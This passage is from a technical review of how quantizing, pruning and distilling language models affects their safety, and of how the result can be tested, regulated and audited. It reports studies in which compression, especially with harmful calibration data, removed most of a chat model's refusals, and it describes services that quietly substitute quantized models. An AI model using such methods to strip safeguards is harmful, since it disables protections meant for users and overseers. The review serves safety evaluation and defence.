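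Depth is a major obstacle because a worst-case bound must cover the case where errors never cancel. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, and each input may be off by 0.03. In the worst case, the sum is off by 100 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.3. Two more such layers raise the bound to 30. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error would stay near 0.03, because √100 × 0.1 = 1. Li and colleagues saw a related effect in their digit classifiers, where the range they could certify at 99.99% agreement was about half as wide with four layers as with three.

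Transformers, the networks behind language models, add another difficulty because their attention heads multiply activations by each other. If compression changes a by Δa and b by Δb, their product changes by

a · Δb + b · Δa + Δa · Δb

so large activations magnify small errors. The result then passes through softmax, which has no straight pieces to check one by one. Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

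Existing work on transformers doesn't prove that a compressed model always matches the original. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tests its method on small sentiment classifiers, apparently with one to three layers, but doesn't compare an original with a compressed version. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares different software implementations of language models, rather than original and compressed models. Its method relies partly on rules that have only passed random tests, so it could accept two implementations that differ.

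It is unclear whether anyone has proved that a rounded or pruned transformer, even a tiny one, is equivalent to the original over a whole region of inputs. The certified edits to GPT-2's output layer cover only a fixed list of contexts. Running both models on every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens.

### Error bounds for single layers

For language models of practical size, there are guarantees about one layer at a time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, proved the first error bounds for GPTQ, which corrects each rounding error by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded. If we leave out a small stabilizing term that GPTQ uses in practice, the error in one output of a layer is

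‖Xw − Xq‖² = Σₜ (vₜ − qₜ)² · dₜ²

Here X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration sample, w the original weights and q the rounded ones. The value of weight t just before rounding, after all earlier corrections, is vₜ. The number dₜ measures how much of input t the later inputs can't reproduce. GPTQ cancels the error from the part they can reproduce by adjusting their weights. The remaining errors are at right angles to each other, so the total squared error is the sum of their squares.

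In the four-weight example, the inputs are equal, so adjusting later weights fully cancels the first three rounding errors. The last weight is −1.18 by the time GPTQ reaches it. Rounding it to −1.12 leaves an error of 0.06, which equals the difference between the rounded and original sums. In general, if the grid is wide enough for the adjusted weights, each rounding error is at most half a step, so the error can be bounded before any rounding. The analysis also justifies the common practice of rounding the weights with the largest inputs first, because the errors that can't be corrected then fall on small inputs.

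Even a small total error can change an answer if it is concentrated in one output. If a layer has 10,000 outputs and the total error ‖Xw − Xq‖ over all of them is 1, each output might be off by 0.01, or one might be off by 1 and the rest exact. If the preferred option leads by 0.5, an error of 0.01 in each score can't change the order, but an error of 1 in a single score can. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also bound the largest single error, for a version of GPTQ that rounds up or down at random. On a grid with steps of 0.16, a weight of 0.07 is rounded up to 0.16 about 44% of the time and down to 0 otherwise, which keeps its average at 0.07.

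These bounds apply to a single layer and to the calibration texts. They don't limit the error on other texts, where GPTQ's corrections may do harm, and they don't imply a limit on perplexity or task accuracy. Chaining them through dozens of layers would bring back the problem of errors that grow with depth.

### Proofs about real numbers

Most of these proofs assume the networks calculate with exact real numbers, but chips round after almost every step. Soltanalian (2026), in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, gives an extreme example. A network starts at 0 and adds 1/D in each of D layers, so in exact arithmetic it always ends at 1. If D is 100 and the chip rounds the running total to the nearest 0.1 after each layer, rounding removes every addition of 0.01 and the network ends at 0. A proof that the output is 1 would be correct for exact arithmetic but would not hold for the network running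 on the chip.

Rounding matters at ordinary precision too. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a proof that two outputs differ by less than 0.001 in exact arithmetic may not hold for the outputs a chip computes. According to Teuber and colleagues, no available equivalence tool has a principled argument that its proofs hold in floating-point arithmetic. They left quantized networks out of their tests for this reason, although quantization is the most common way to compress a language model. They mention QEBVerif, a tool that other researchers designed specifically for quantized networks.

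### Proving accuracy instead of equivalence

Equivalence also preserves the original's faults. If the original model gives dangerous instructions in response to a particular jailbreak, a losslessly coded copy does the same. A compressed model that corrected one of the original's mistakes would fail a test of top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues explicitly assume that the original network is trustworthy, an assumption the equivalence proof can't establish.

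An alternative is to prove that a model does its task well, without comparing it to another model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for tiny transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them would prove how well it performs. The researchers wanted shorter proofs, based on an understanding of how the model works.

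They found that the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so a 10 gets about 40 times as much attention as a 7. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace further parts of the calculation with worst-case limits. The table gives averages over 151 models trained from different random seeds.

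| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement of the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy takes about four million times less computation than running every input. But the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and for 100,000 tokens that cube is 10¹⁵. Shorter proofs than this guarantee lower accuracy because the explanation is incomplete, and they must use worst-case bounds for whatever it leaves out. Gross and colleagues identify the way these unexplained errors compound as a key challenge. Some of their crudest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

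The method also needs an exact definition of success. The task "output the largest number" has one, but nobody has written a comparable definition of a truthful answer or a dangerous request.

Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have extended the work on compact proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which lists both papers, recommends such proofs for judging explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. They translate transformers into weighted automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and for which verification tools already exist. They say language models are currently verified mainly by probing and testing.

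A compact proof combines a general argument, valid for any weights in the same architecture, with a calculation on one particular set of weights. A developer could therefore repeat the calculation on a rounded or pruned model and get a guarantee for that model directly, without proving that it matches the original. The guarantee would probably be weaker if compression had degraded the structure that the proof relies on.

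## Can the guarantees be built into the compression itself?

Developers apply the tests, thresholds and proofs described so far after they have compressed a model. The compression itself usually has a narrower aim. GPTQ, for example, minimizes the squared error in each layer's output, averaged over a calibration sample, so it preserves a behaviour only if losing that behaviour would raise the average error.

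Suppose one token in 1,000 of the sample comes from a dangerous request, and the error is initially the same on all text. A change that cuts the error on ordinary text by 1% then lowers the average error even if it makes the error on dangerous requests ten times as large. If the sample contains no such requests, the error on them doesn't affect the average.

### Changing the calibration sample

The simplest remedy is to choose different calibration texts. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) was the first extensive study of this choice. It found that the choice substantially changed how well compressed models did on downstream tasks.

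The choice of calibration data matters most at low precision. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (*Task-Circuit Quantization*, 2025) quantized Llama-3-8B with GPTQ, calibrating it on either web text or school mathematics problems. At 3 bits, the model solved 17.5% of GSM8K problems when calibrated on web text and 52.0% when calibrated on mathematics. At 4 bits the scores were 62.6% and 65.0%, and at 8 bits they were almost equal.

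A sample that favours one ability can damage another. Von Rad and colleagues replaced web text with mathematics and science questions when pruning half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights. This raised the pruned model's GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55%, compared with 76.8% for the original, and the pruned models kept their scores on knowledge tests. The same sample did not significantly improve the reasoning of quantized models, and one of them fell from 79.55 to 54.57 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Von Rad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zeng and colleagues in which adjusting the sample improved multilingual performance.

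Harmful texts in the sample can seriously weaken a model's safety when the compression method also fine-tunes the model on them. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 4-bit method of this kind, AQLM, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original model followed 0.3% of harmful instructions. It followed 18.5% after compression with ten ordinary conversations, and 77.4% after compression with ten harmful instructions and harmful answers. GPTQ is designed only to reproduce the original's activations, so giving it dangerous requests together with the original's refusals should help to preserve those refusals, but none of these studies tested that.

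### Adding safety to the objective

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, kept an ordinary sample of 128 Wikipedia texts and changed what the quantizer minimizes. Their alignment-aware method compares the compressed model with the original chat model and with its base model, the version that existed before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The loss is

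loss = KL(p_original ‖ p_compressed) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_compressed)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q) is zero when the probability lists p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the compressed model close to the original and away from the base model. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the original assigns the highest probabilities, and the second covers the 500 on which the original and the base model differ most.

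Wee and colleagues tested this with both weights and activations at 4 bits. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench, which tests knowledge of what is safe. Adding the second term to the quantizer raised the quantized model's score from 57.5 to 60.1, but also raised its perplexity from 8.29 to 8.41. Quantizing Llama-2-7B took only slightly longer, about 26 minutes instead of 22. A version that minimized only the squared error had the lowest squared error of all the versions but scored just 57.2 for safety.

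The gain is less certain because 60.1 was the best score across several values of α. The score was 58.1 at α = 0.5 and 59.0 at α = 1. SafetyBench also measures knowledge more than refusals, although Wee and colleagues report that their method also did best against jailbreaks on Qwen2-7B.

Minimizing the loss also doesn't produce an exact copy of the original. Suppose the original begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the base model's figures are 20% and 80%. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the compressed model says "Sorry" 97.8% of the time. With α = 0.75, the value that Wee and colleagues chose, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero. They state in their appendix that, for α = 1, the loss is lowest when the compressed model exactly matches the original, but the same example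 contradicts this. The missing minimum may help explain why perplexity reached 69,031 at α = 1 when both terms covered the whole vocabulary. It was 8.43 when the terms were limited to 500 tokens.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used quantization to restore safety that a model had already lost. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals, especially if the training data contain harmful examples. Tan and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on each layer of the safe chat model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then quantized the fine-tuned model with a different loss for each kind of request:

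- **Harmless:** ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖², the usual error in the layer's output
- **Harmful:** λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

Here h and ĥ are the activations before and after quantization, and w·ĥ + b is the classifier's score, which is positive for requests classified as harmful. Without the factor λ, the second loss is 3.05 at a score of −3, 0.69 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. Minimizing it moves harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the boundary. The score resembles the distance along the refusal direction that Kadadekar suggested measuring.

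Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that were 20% harmful, which gave it a harmfulness score of 51.0 on AdvBench. Their 8-bit version scored 11.0, and its accuracy on MMLU was 47.3%, compared with 47.9%. Making this version took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The method needs a list of harmful requests but no safe answers to them.

### Choosing which weights to spare

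Another approach leaves the most important weights unrounded. Xiao and colleagues' method, Task-Circuit Quantization (TACQ), gives each weight the score

score = |w| · |∂L/∂w| · |ŵ − w|

where L is the loss on a chosen task. The slope ∂L/∂w says how fast that loss changes with the weight, and ŵ − w is how far rounding would move the weight, so their product estimates the damage from rounding it. The factor |w| raises the score of large weights that happen to lie close to a rounding step. TACQ keeps the top 0.35% or so of the weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest with GPTQ.

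In the four-weight example, plain rounding changes the weights by 0.02, 0.01, 0.07 and 0. If all the slopes are 1, the scores are about 0.016, 0.003, 0.005 and 0, so the method would spare the first weight, 0.82. If the task were ten times as sensitive to the third weight, that weight would score 0.049 and the method would spare it instead.

Xiao and colleagues compared TACQ with plain GPTQ and with SliM-LLM, which gives more bits to important groups of weights. They calibrated all three on examples of the task itself.

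| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Bits per weight | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| GPTQ | 3.00 | 52.0% | 56.3% |
| SliM-LLM | 3.125 | 66.2% | 62.0% |
| TACQ | 3.12 | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1% | 34.8% |
| TACQ | 2.10 | 36.1% | 49.2% |

TACQ helps most at 2 bits, but the model still loses half of its ability in school mathematics. The main tests covered knowledge, mathematics and database queries, not safety.

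Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, applied a similar idea to fairness and safety. They measured each weight's importance I as the average squared slope of a loss, and ranked the weights by

score = (I_fairness − β · I_general) + (I_safety − β · I_general)

Subtracting general importance picks out weights that matter more for fairness or safety than for predicting ordinary text. But the method kept the top 60% of the weights at 16 bits and stored the others at 4, which averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, or 70% of the original size. DFloat11, the lossless format, reaches about the same size without changing any weight, so at this setting a developer who mainly wants to save memory has little reason to accept rounding.

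*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prune a model while preserving lie detection, in which a small classifier uses the model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. With their most reliable type of classifier, accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original Llama 3.1 8B to 85.6% after pruning with Wanda removed half of the weights. To limit this loss, Fu and colleagues removed fewer weights from the middle layers, where true and false statements are easiest to tell apart. In the first ten layers, they used an existing method, OWL, which removes fewer weights from layers with many unusually important ones.

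This raised accuracy to 87.9%, compared with 87.8% for OWL alone. Allocating the pruning only by how well each layer separated true from false statements gave 84.4%, worse than pruning all layers equally. Adding texts about common misconceptions to the calibration sample raised the new method's accuracy to 88.7% with this classifier but lowered it with the three other types of classifier. The method protects an auditor's ability to detect false statements, which is different from making the model truthful. The added texts only slightly improved the pruned model's own answers on TruthfulQA.

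### Matching the teacher's internal components

A student has no original weights to spare, but its training can cover more than the teacher's outputs. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, also trained selected attention heads in the student to resemble heads in the teacher. They started from heads that earlier research had linked to a task. To pair them, they disabled each head in turn and matched student and teacher heads whose removal left similar performance. The loss is

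loss = task loss + λ · Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the pairs. CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares how two heads arrange the same inputs, so it works even if the heads have different sizes. It calculates how similar each input's activations are to every other input's, separately for each head, then compares the two sets of similarities. If a teacher's head outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three inputs and a student's outputs 10, 20 and 30, CKA is 1. If the student's outputs 10, 30 and 20, CKA is 0.25.

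Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on entity tracking (remembering which box holds which object) and theory of mind (working out what a character in a story believes).

| Model | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8B | 85% | 76% |
| Student, 3B, before distillation | 72% | 58% |
| Student, 3B, ordinary distillation | 78% | 63% |
| Student, 3B, circuit distillation | 82% | 65% |
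| Student, 3B, heads paired at random | 63% | 49% |

Circuit distillation beat ordinary distillation, even though on entity tracking it trained only about 11% of the student's attention heads. Pairing heads at random gave a poor result, which shows that matching the right heads matters. With a 1-billion-parameter student, the gains over ordinary distillation were 2 and 4 points.

The method needs access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit for the ability, and a student that already has a weak version of it. The last condition may often fail, since Haskins and Adams found that DistilGPT2 had no counterpart to one of its teacher's attention heads. To transfer refusals this way, researchers would first have to find the circuit that produces them.

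### Repairing a compressed model

Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, repairs a model after quantization. It has three steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the compressed model. Label the original's answer y₊ as preferred and the compressed model's answer y₋ as dispreferred.
2. Score the weights by how strongly they affect the loss on the calibration examples, and select the top share. Repeat this from time to time during training.
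3. Train only the selected weights, using a standard method for learning from preferences, and store the changes at low precision.

The training loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

where π₀ is an answer's probability before the repair, π is its current probability and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the repair doubles the probability of the original's answer and halves that of the other, and β is 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

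Q-resafe reduced the share of harmful instructions that a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat followed from 42.2% to 1.8%, close to the original model's 0.3%. It updated 60% of the weights in 1.2 hours on one graphics processor. Updating only 20% took half an hour but left the share at 13.9%. In another comparison, training without selecting weights reached the same 2.4% share as Q-resafe but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2, so the selection mainly saves time.

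The repair always treats the original model's answer as better, so the compressed model also learns the original's mistakes. The results depend on the prompts used in the repair. With harmless conversations, the repaired Llama followed harmful instructions at a rate 1.5 percentage points higher than the original did. When the data included harmful examples, the gap was 13.6 points.

### Does protection carry over?

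Protecting the weights that matter for one task helps less on another, especially at low precision. Xiao and colleagues tested TACQ on humanities questions after using different texts to choose which weights to protect. At 2 bits, accuracy was 48.0% when they used humanities questions, 37.6% with science and engineering questions and 31.2% with Wikipedia text. At 3 bits, the figures were much closer, at 60.2%, 59.9% and 56.5%.

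The benefit also differs between models. Wee and colleagues' loss function raised the SafetyBench score by 2.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Across languages, the evidence is more encouraging for safety than for fairness. Al Hakim and colleagues used English requests to choose the safety-critical weights, and safety also improved in Korean and Arabic, but some fairness results got worse.

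Several of these tests resemble the data that guided the protection. For example, Al Hakim and colleagues used AdvBench to choose weights, and Chen and colleagues both took harmful examples from AdvBench and measured safety on it. A developer should therefore test a protected model on kinds of attack that played no part in the compression.

### From a penalty to a constraint

None of these methods guarantees the behaviour it tries to protect. They add a penalty, spare some weights or train on examples, and the evidence that they work is a better score. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a method minimizes the sum of the reconstruction error and the share of dangerous requests that the compressed model answers. A model with an error of 1.00 that answers 10% of them totals 1.10, and a model with an error of 1.15 that answers 1% totals 1.16. The method would produce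 the first model because its total is lower. Capping the share at 2% would rule that model out, however small its reconstruction error.

A compression method with a real constraint would find

the smallest compressed model for which the certificate passes

The certificate could be statistical. A developer could make versions at 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 bits and test them in that order on the same 299 harmful requests, stopping at the first version that fails to refuse them all. If a version refuses all 299, the developer can certify with 95% confidence that it answers at most 1% of such requests. Testing several versions requires no statistical correction, provided the developer made them without using the test requests. This is because an unsafe version can be certified only if the first unsafe version in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

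A more flexible search could choose 8 or 4 bits separately for each of 32 layers, undoing any change that makes the certificate fail. There are 2³² possible results, so the Occam argument adds 32 bits to the calculation:

n = (32 · ln 2 + ln 20) / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 2,500

About 2,500 requests without a failure would then be enough, whatever order the search followed. Eamaz and Soltanalian's limit on average damage could be a further condition. If the original model answers some of the test requests, the developer has to accept a looser limit or use more requests.

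With a logical certificate, the constraint would cover every input in a stated region. *CEG4N* (2022) implements this for small networks. An optimizer generates a quantized network, and a verifier either proves it equivalent to the original or finds an input on which the two differ, which the optimizer uses to generate the next candidate. The method worked on networks that classify flowers, seeds and handwritten digits and on one for aircraft collision avoidance. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) uses the required property to determine the design of a 1-bit network before training. Scale limits both approaches, because a method that lowers precision only when a proof succeeds can compress only networks that the verifier can handle.

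## Who must re-test a compressed model before release?

A developer usually evaluates a model at full precision, but users often run a compressed version. That version may come from the developer, a hosting company cutting costs, or a volunteer who converted the weights for llama.cpp. Any of these versions may answer requests that the original refused. Current rules rarely require anyone to test them again.

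### Recording what was tested

In the August 2026 essay that called for new tests of compressed models, Ferrara made three proposals:

1. Evaluations should record the precision and configuration of the version they cover.
2. Tests of quantized models should include long, open-ended answers as well as refusals and multiple-choice questions.
3. Tests should cover more than one language.

Recording the precision takes almost no effort, and the case for it doesn't depend on Ferrara's bias measurements, which were nearly as high in the uncompressed model. The revised paper supports open-ended tests mainly at very low precision, where Qwen could pass the checks on refusals and multiple-choice bias but often just repeated the prompt in longer answers. To support testing in several languages, Ferrara cites Al Hakim and colleagues, who found that compression did the most damage outside English.

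The precision has to be measured, because file names are unreliable. In the measurements in the first version of the paper, labels overstated compression by 11 to 40%, because quantizers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. The "4-bit" Qwen file averaged 5.2 bits per weight and the "1-bit" one 1.13. Ferrara's essay states instead that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. That factor is probably the total compression, since 16 bits is about 3 times 5.2 and 14 times 1.13.

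Labels can be even less accurate. Patodiya (2026) found in *Broken on Arrival* that "2-bit" and "3-bit" files of a model with half a billion parameters used 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. The rows of the model's weight matrices don't divide evenly into the blocks of 256 weights that those formats need, so the software had stored many of the matrices in 4-bit types instead.

Even the measured number of bits is an incomplete record. Ferrara points out that two identical files can compute at different precision, because the server's software helps determine whether the arithmetic runs at 16 bits or 4. A full record would identify the exact file, the compression method, any calibration sample and the software that ran the test.

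### Published files that do not work

Patodiya tested whether published files work at all, using the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The sample was the 305 files, from 15 model lines, that could write code and follow instructions, had a stated precision and took up at most 8 GB. Each file first attempted 15 easy programming tasks. A file went on to a full set of 164 tasks if it solved at most two of these while higher-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight.

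Seven of the 305 files (2.3%) solved at most six of the 164 tasks, and six of those seven solved none. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. The failure rate among the 48 files of that kind was 14.6%. The failures were not always obvious. When asked for a function that measures the length of a text, one model wrote a fluent introduction and the function's opening lines but left out the code that measures the length.

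Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights and got the same numbers, so none of the five was corrupted. The software had quantized them without calibration data. With calibration data, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three of its four failing precisions. But the 1.5-billion-parameter version worked without calibration. Checking that a file is intact or that its compression method is on an approved list therefore can't replace running the model.

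How a model is packaged also affects its performance. Among 22 popular files that volunteers had uploaded to another site, Hugging Face, two lacked the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Adding it raised the two models' scores from 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks to 98 and 101.

In October 2026, two months after the first test, Ollama's library still offered the five rebuilt files with no warning on their pages. Patodiya tested only Python programming, so the number of files that work but no longer refuse harmful requests is unknown.

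### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as one. Providers of the most advanced models can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The reporting duties under California's SB 53 are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (California Legislature).

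| Rules | If the developer compresses its own model | If someone else compresses it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | It is still the same model, so existing duties continue | No new duties unless the change is very large |
| Code of Practice | New assessment if the change undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable | Applies only to signatories that count as providers |
| SB 53 | New report if the version is "substantially modified" | No duty for a company that has never trained a frontier model |

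The EU guidelines list quantization and distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The list doesn't include pruning, but it is open-ended. The guidelines treat all of a developer's later work on a model as part of that same model's life cycle. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date, though many open-source models are exempt. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also keep assessing that risk. The guidelines don't say that a quantized version needs its own tests.

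Anyone else who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Quantization after training uses far less computation than that. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third would mean training on another 5 trillion, whereas GPTQ does no training. Because the threshold is only indicative, quantization that removed most of a model's refusals might still count as a significant change in risk, but someone would have to test the model to find out.

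Distillation is harder to classify. The guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, so a student trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally fall below the systemic-risk threshold even if its teacher used 3 × 10²⁵. Generating non-public training text can raise the student's total. So can reusing existing weights, which means a student that starts as a pruned copy of its teacher takes on the teacher's total. If the same developer trains a student from scratch, it is unclear whether the student is a new model or a later stage of the teacher. A company that trains another developer's model on a teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama, falls under the one-third test.

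The Code of Practice comes closer to requiring new tests, although it mentions none of the three compression methods. It counts widely used versions as part of the model, and the developer must tell the EU's AI Office how the versions differ in their risks and safeguards. A new assessment is required before a deliberately changed model is released, but only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the change undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable. In Kadadekar's study, some files kept their quality but lost their refusals, and quality tests would not have given a developer reasonable grounds to reassess those files.

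The Code also reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, it doesn't need outside evaluators. The model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the assessed one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin.
- No known difference between the two could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

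The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which compression is more likely to reduce than increase. But a model that has lost knowledge and also stopped refusing harmful requests could easily meet that condition. The other two conditions depend on what the developer knows or can foresee, and developers can now foresee from published research that a model may lose refusals at low precision.

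How much re-testing matters depends on why the developer considers the original model safe. If the original would be safe even without refusals because it lacks dangerous knowledge, a compressed version is probably safe too. If its safety depends on refusals, the developer needs to test them in every version.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how they decide which modifications are substantial, so a developer could decide that quantization never counts. The report can be part of the system card that developers often publish with a new model, but it doesn't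 have to include the precision of the version tested or the version served. The reporting section doesn't specify whether a distilled student is a modified version of its teacher.

### How much testing is reasonable?

Repeating every evaluation for every file would take too long. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of its evaluations, so evaluating ten versions one after another would take about nine months. Volunteers could not do this, and a strict duty to re-test might stop them from publishing. Repeating every evaluation would also often achieve little, because most studies found 8-bit models nearly unchanged. In Patodiya's study, none of the 257 files outside the group of small, low-bit models met the criteria for failure.

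Basic tests take much less compute. Patodiya's 15 tasks took a median of 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card. *Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the small company Workloft screens quantized models with 50 prompts before using them. Without a graphics card, this takes about 5 minutes for a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 to 12 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. The only model to fail so far was one broken on purpose. Its perplexity looked normal and it didn't repeat itself, but it got every question with a known answer wrong.

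At the larger model's speed, running the 299 harmful requests needed to certify a failure rate of at most 1% would take about an hour, and an equivalence test with 3,780 questions would take about 14 hours. A company with paying customers could run both tests.

A graded duty would therefore be more practical than either a full evaluation or none. The evidence so far suggests roughly these minimum requirements:

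| Compressed version | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Lossless coding | Check that the restored weights match the original's |
| 5 or more bits per weight | Short test of basic abilities and refusals |
| About 4 bits per weight | Larger test of refusals, on both harmful and harmless requests |
| Under 4 bits, pruned or distilled | Repeat the main safety tests and add open-ended answers in several languages |

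The boundaries are approximate. Kadadekar's 4-bit files showed that the compression method matters as well as the number of bits. Even 8-bit models need the short test, since LLM.int8() failed on two of the large models in Lazem and Teahan's study.

The duty to re-test should also depend on how many people use the model. A large hosting company can test the versions it serves, while registries could run the short tests on volunteers' files. Patodiya proposes that registries screen each file, run a longer test on any that does badly, and withhold those that still fail after calibration. Developers could reduce the work of testing by publishing the original model's answer to each test question, as Singh proposes, so that others needn't run the original.

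### Checking which version a service runs

Someone who downloads a model file can compare it with a known copy or, like Patodiya, rebuild it from the original weights. Users of an online service see only its answers, and comparing single answers word for word would cause false alarms because the original model's answers vary too.

Model equality testing, which Patodiya credits to Gao and colleagues, compares the distributions of answers instead. In outline, an auditor could:

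1. Run a trusted copy of the original at a known precision.
2. Send the same prompts to the copy and the service many times, with the same settings.
3. Test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the original answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and a quantized version 55% of the time. If p and q are these two probabilities, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with

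n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² ≈ 1,200

answers from each. Questions on which the original is nearly undecided are the most useful, because a given change in the model's scores then shifts the probabilities most.

A service that uses the quantized version for only some requests is much harder to detect. If it does so for one request in ten, its rate of "yes" answers falls only to 59.5%, and the auditor needs about 119,000 answers from each. This helps explain why Cai and colleagues found that checks based on outputs are unreliable when a service substitutes a quantized model or substitutes only part of the time.

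Detecting a difference doesn't identify its cause, which could be a faulty chat template rather than quantization. When other companies host a developer's model, tests designed for that model can help. The Kimi Vendor Verifier, for example, checks such deployments of the Kimi models. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders have no trusted copy for comparison. They can repeat tests to detect changes in the service, but can't tell whether it ever matched the version the developer evaluated.
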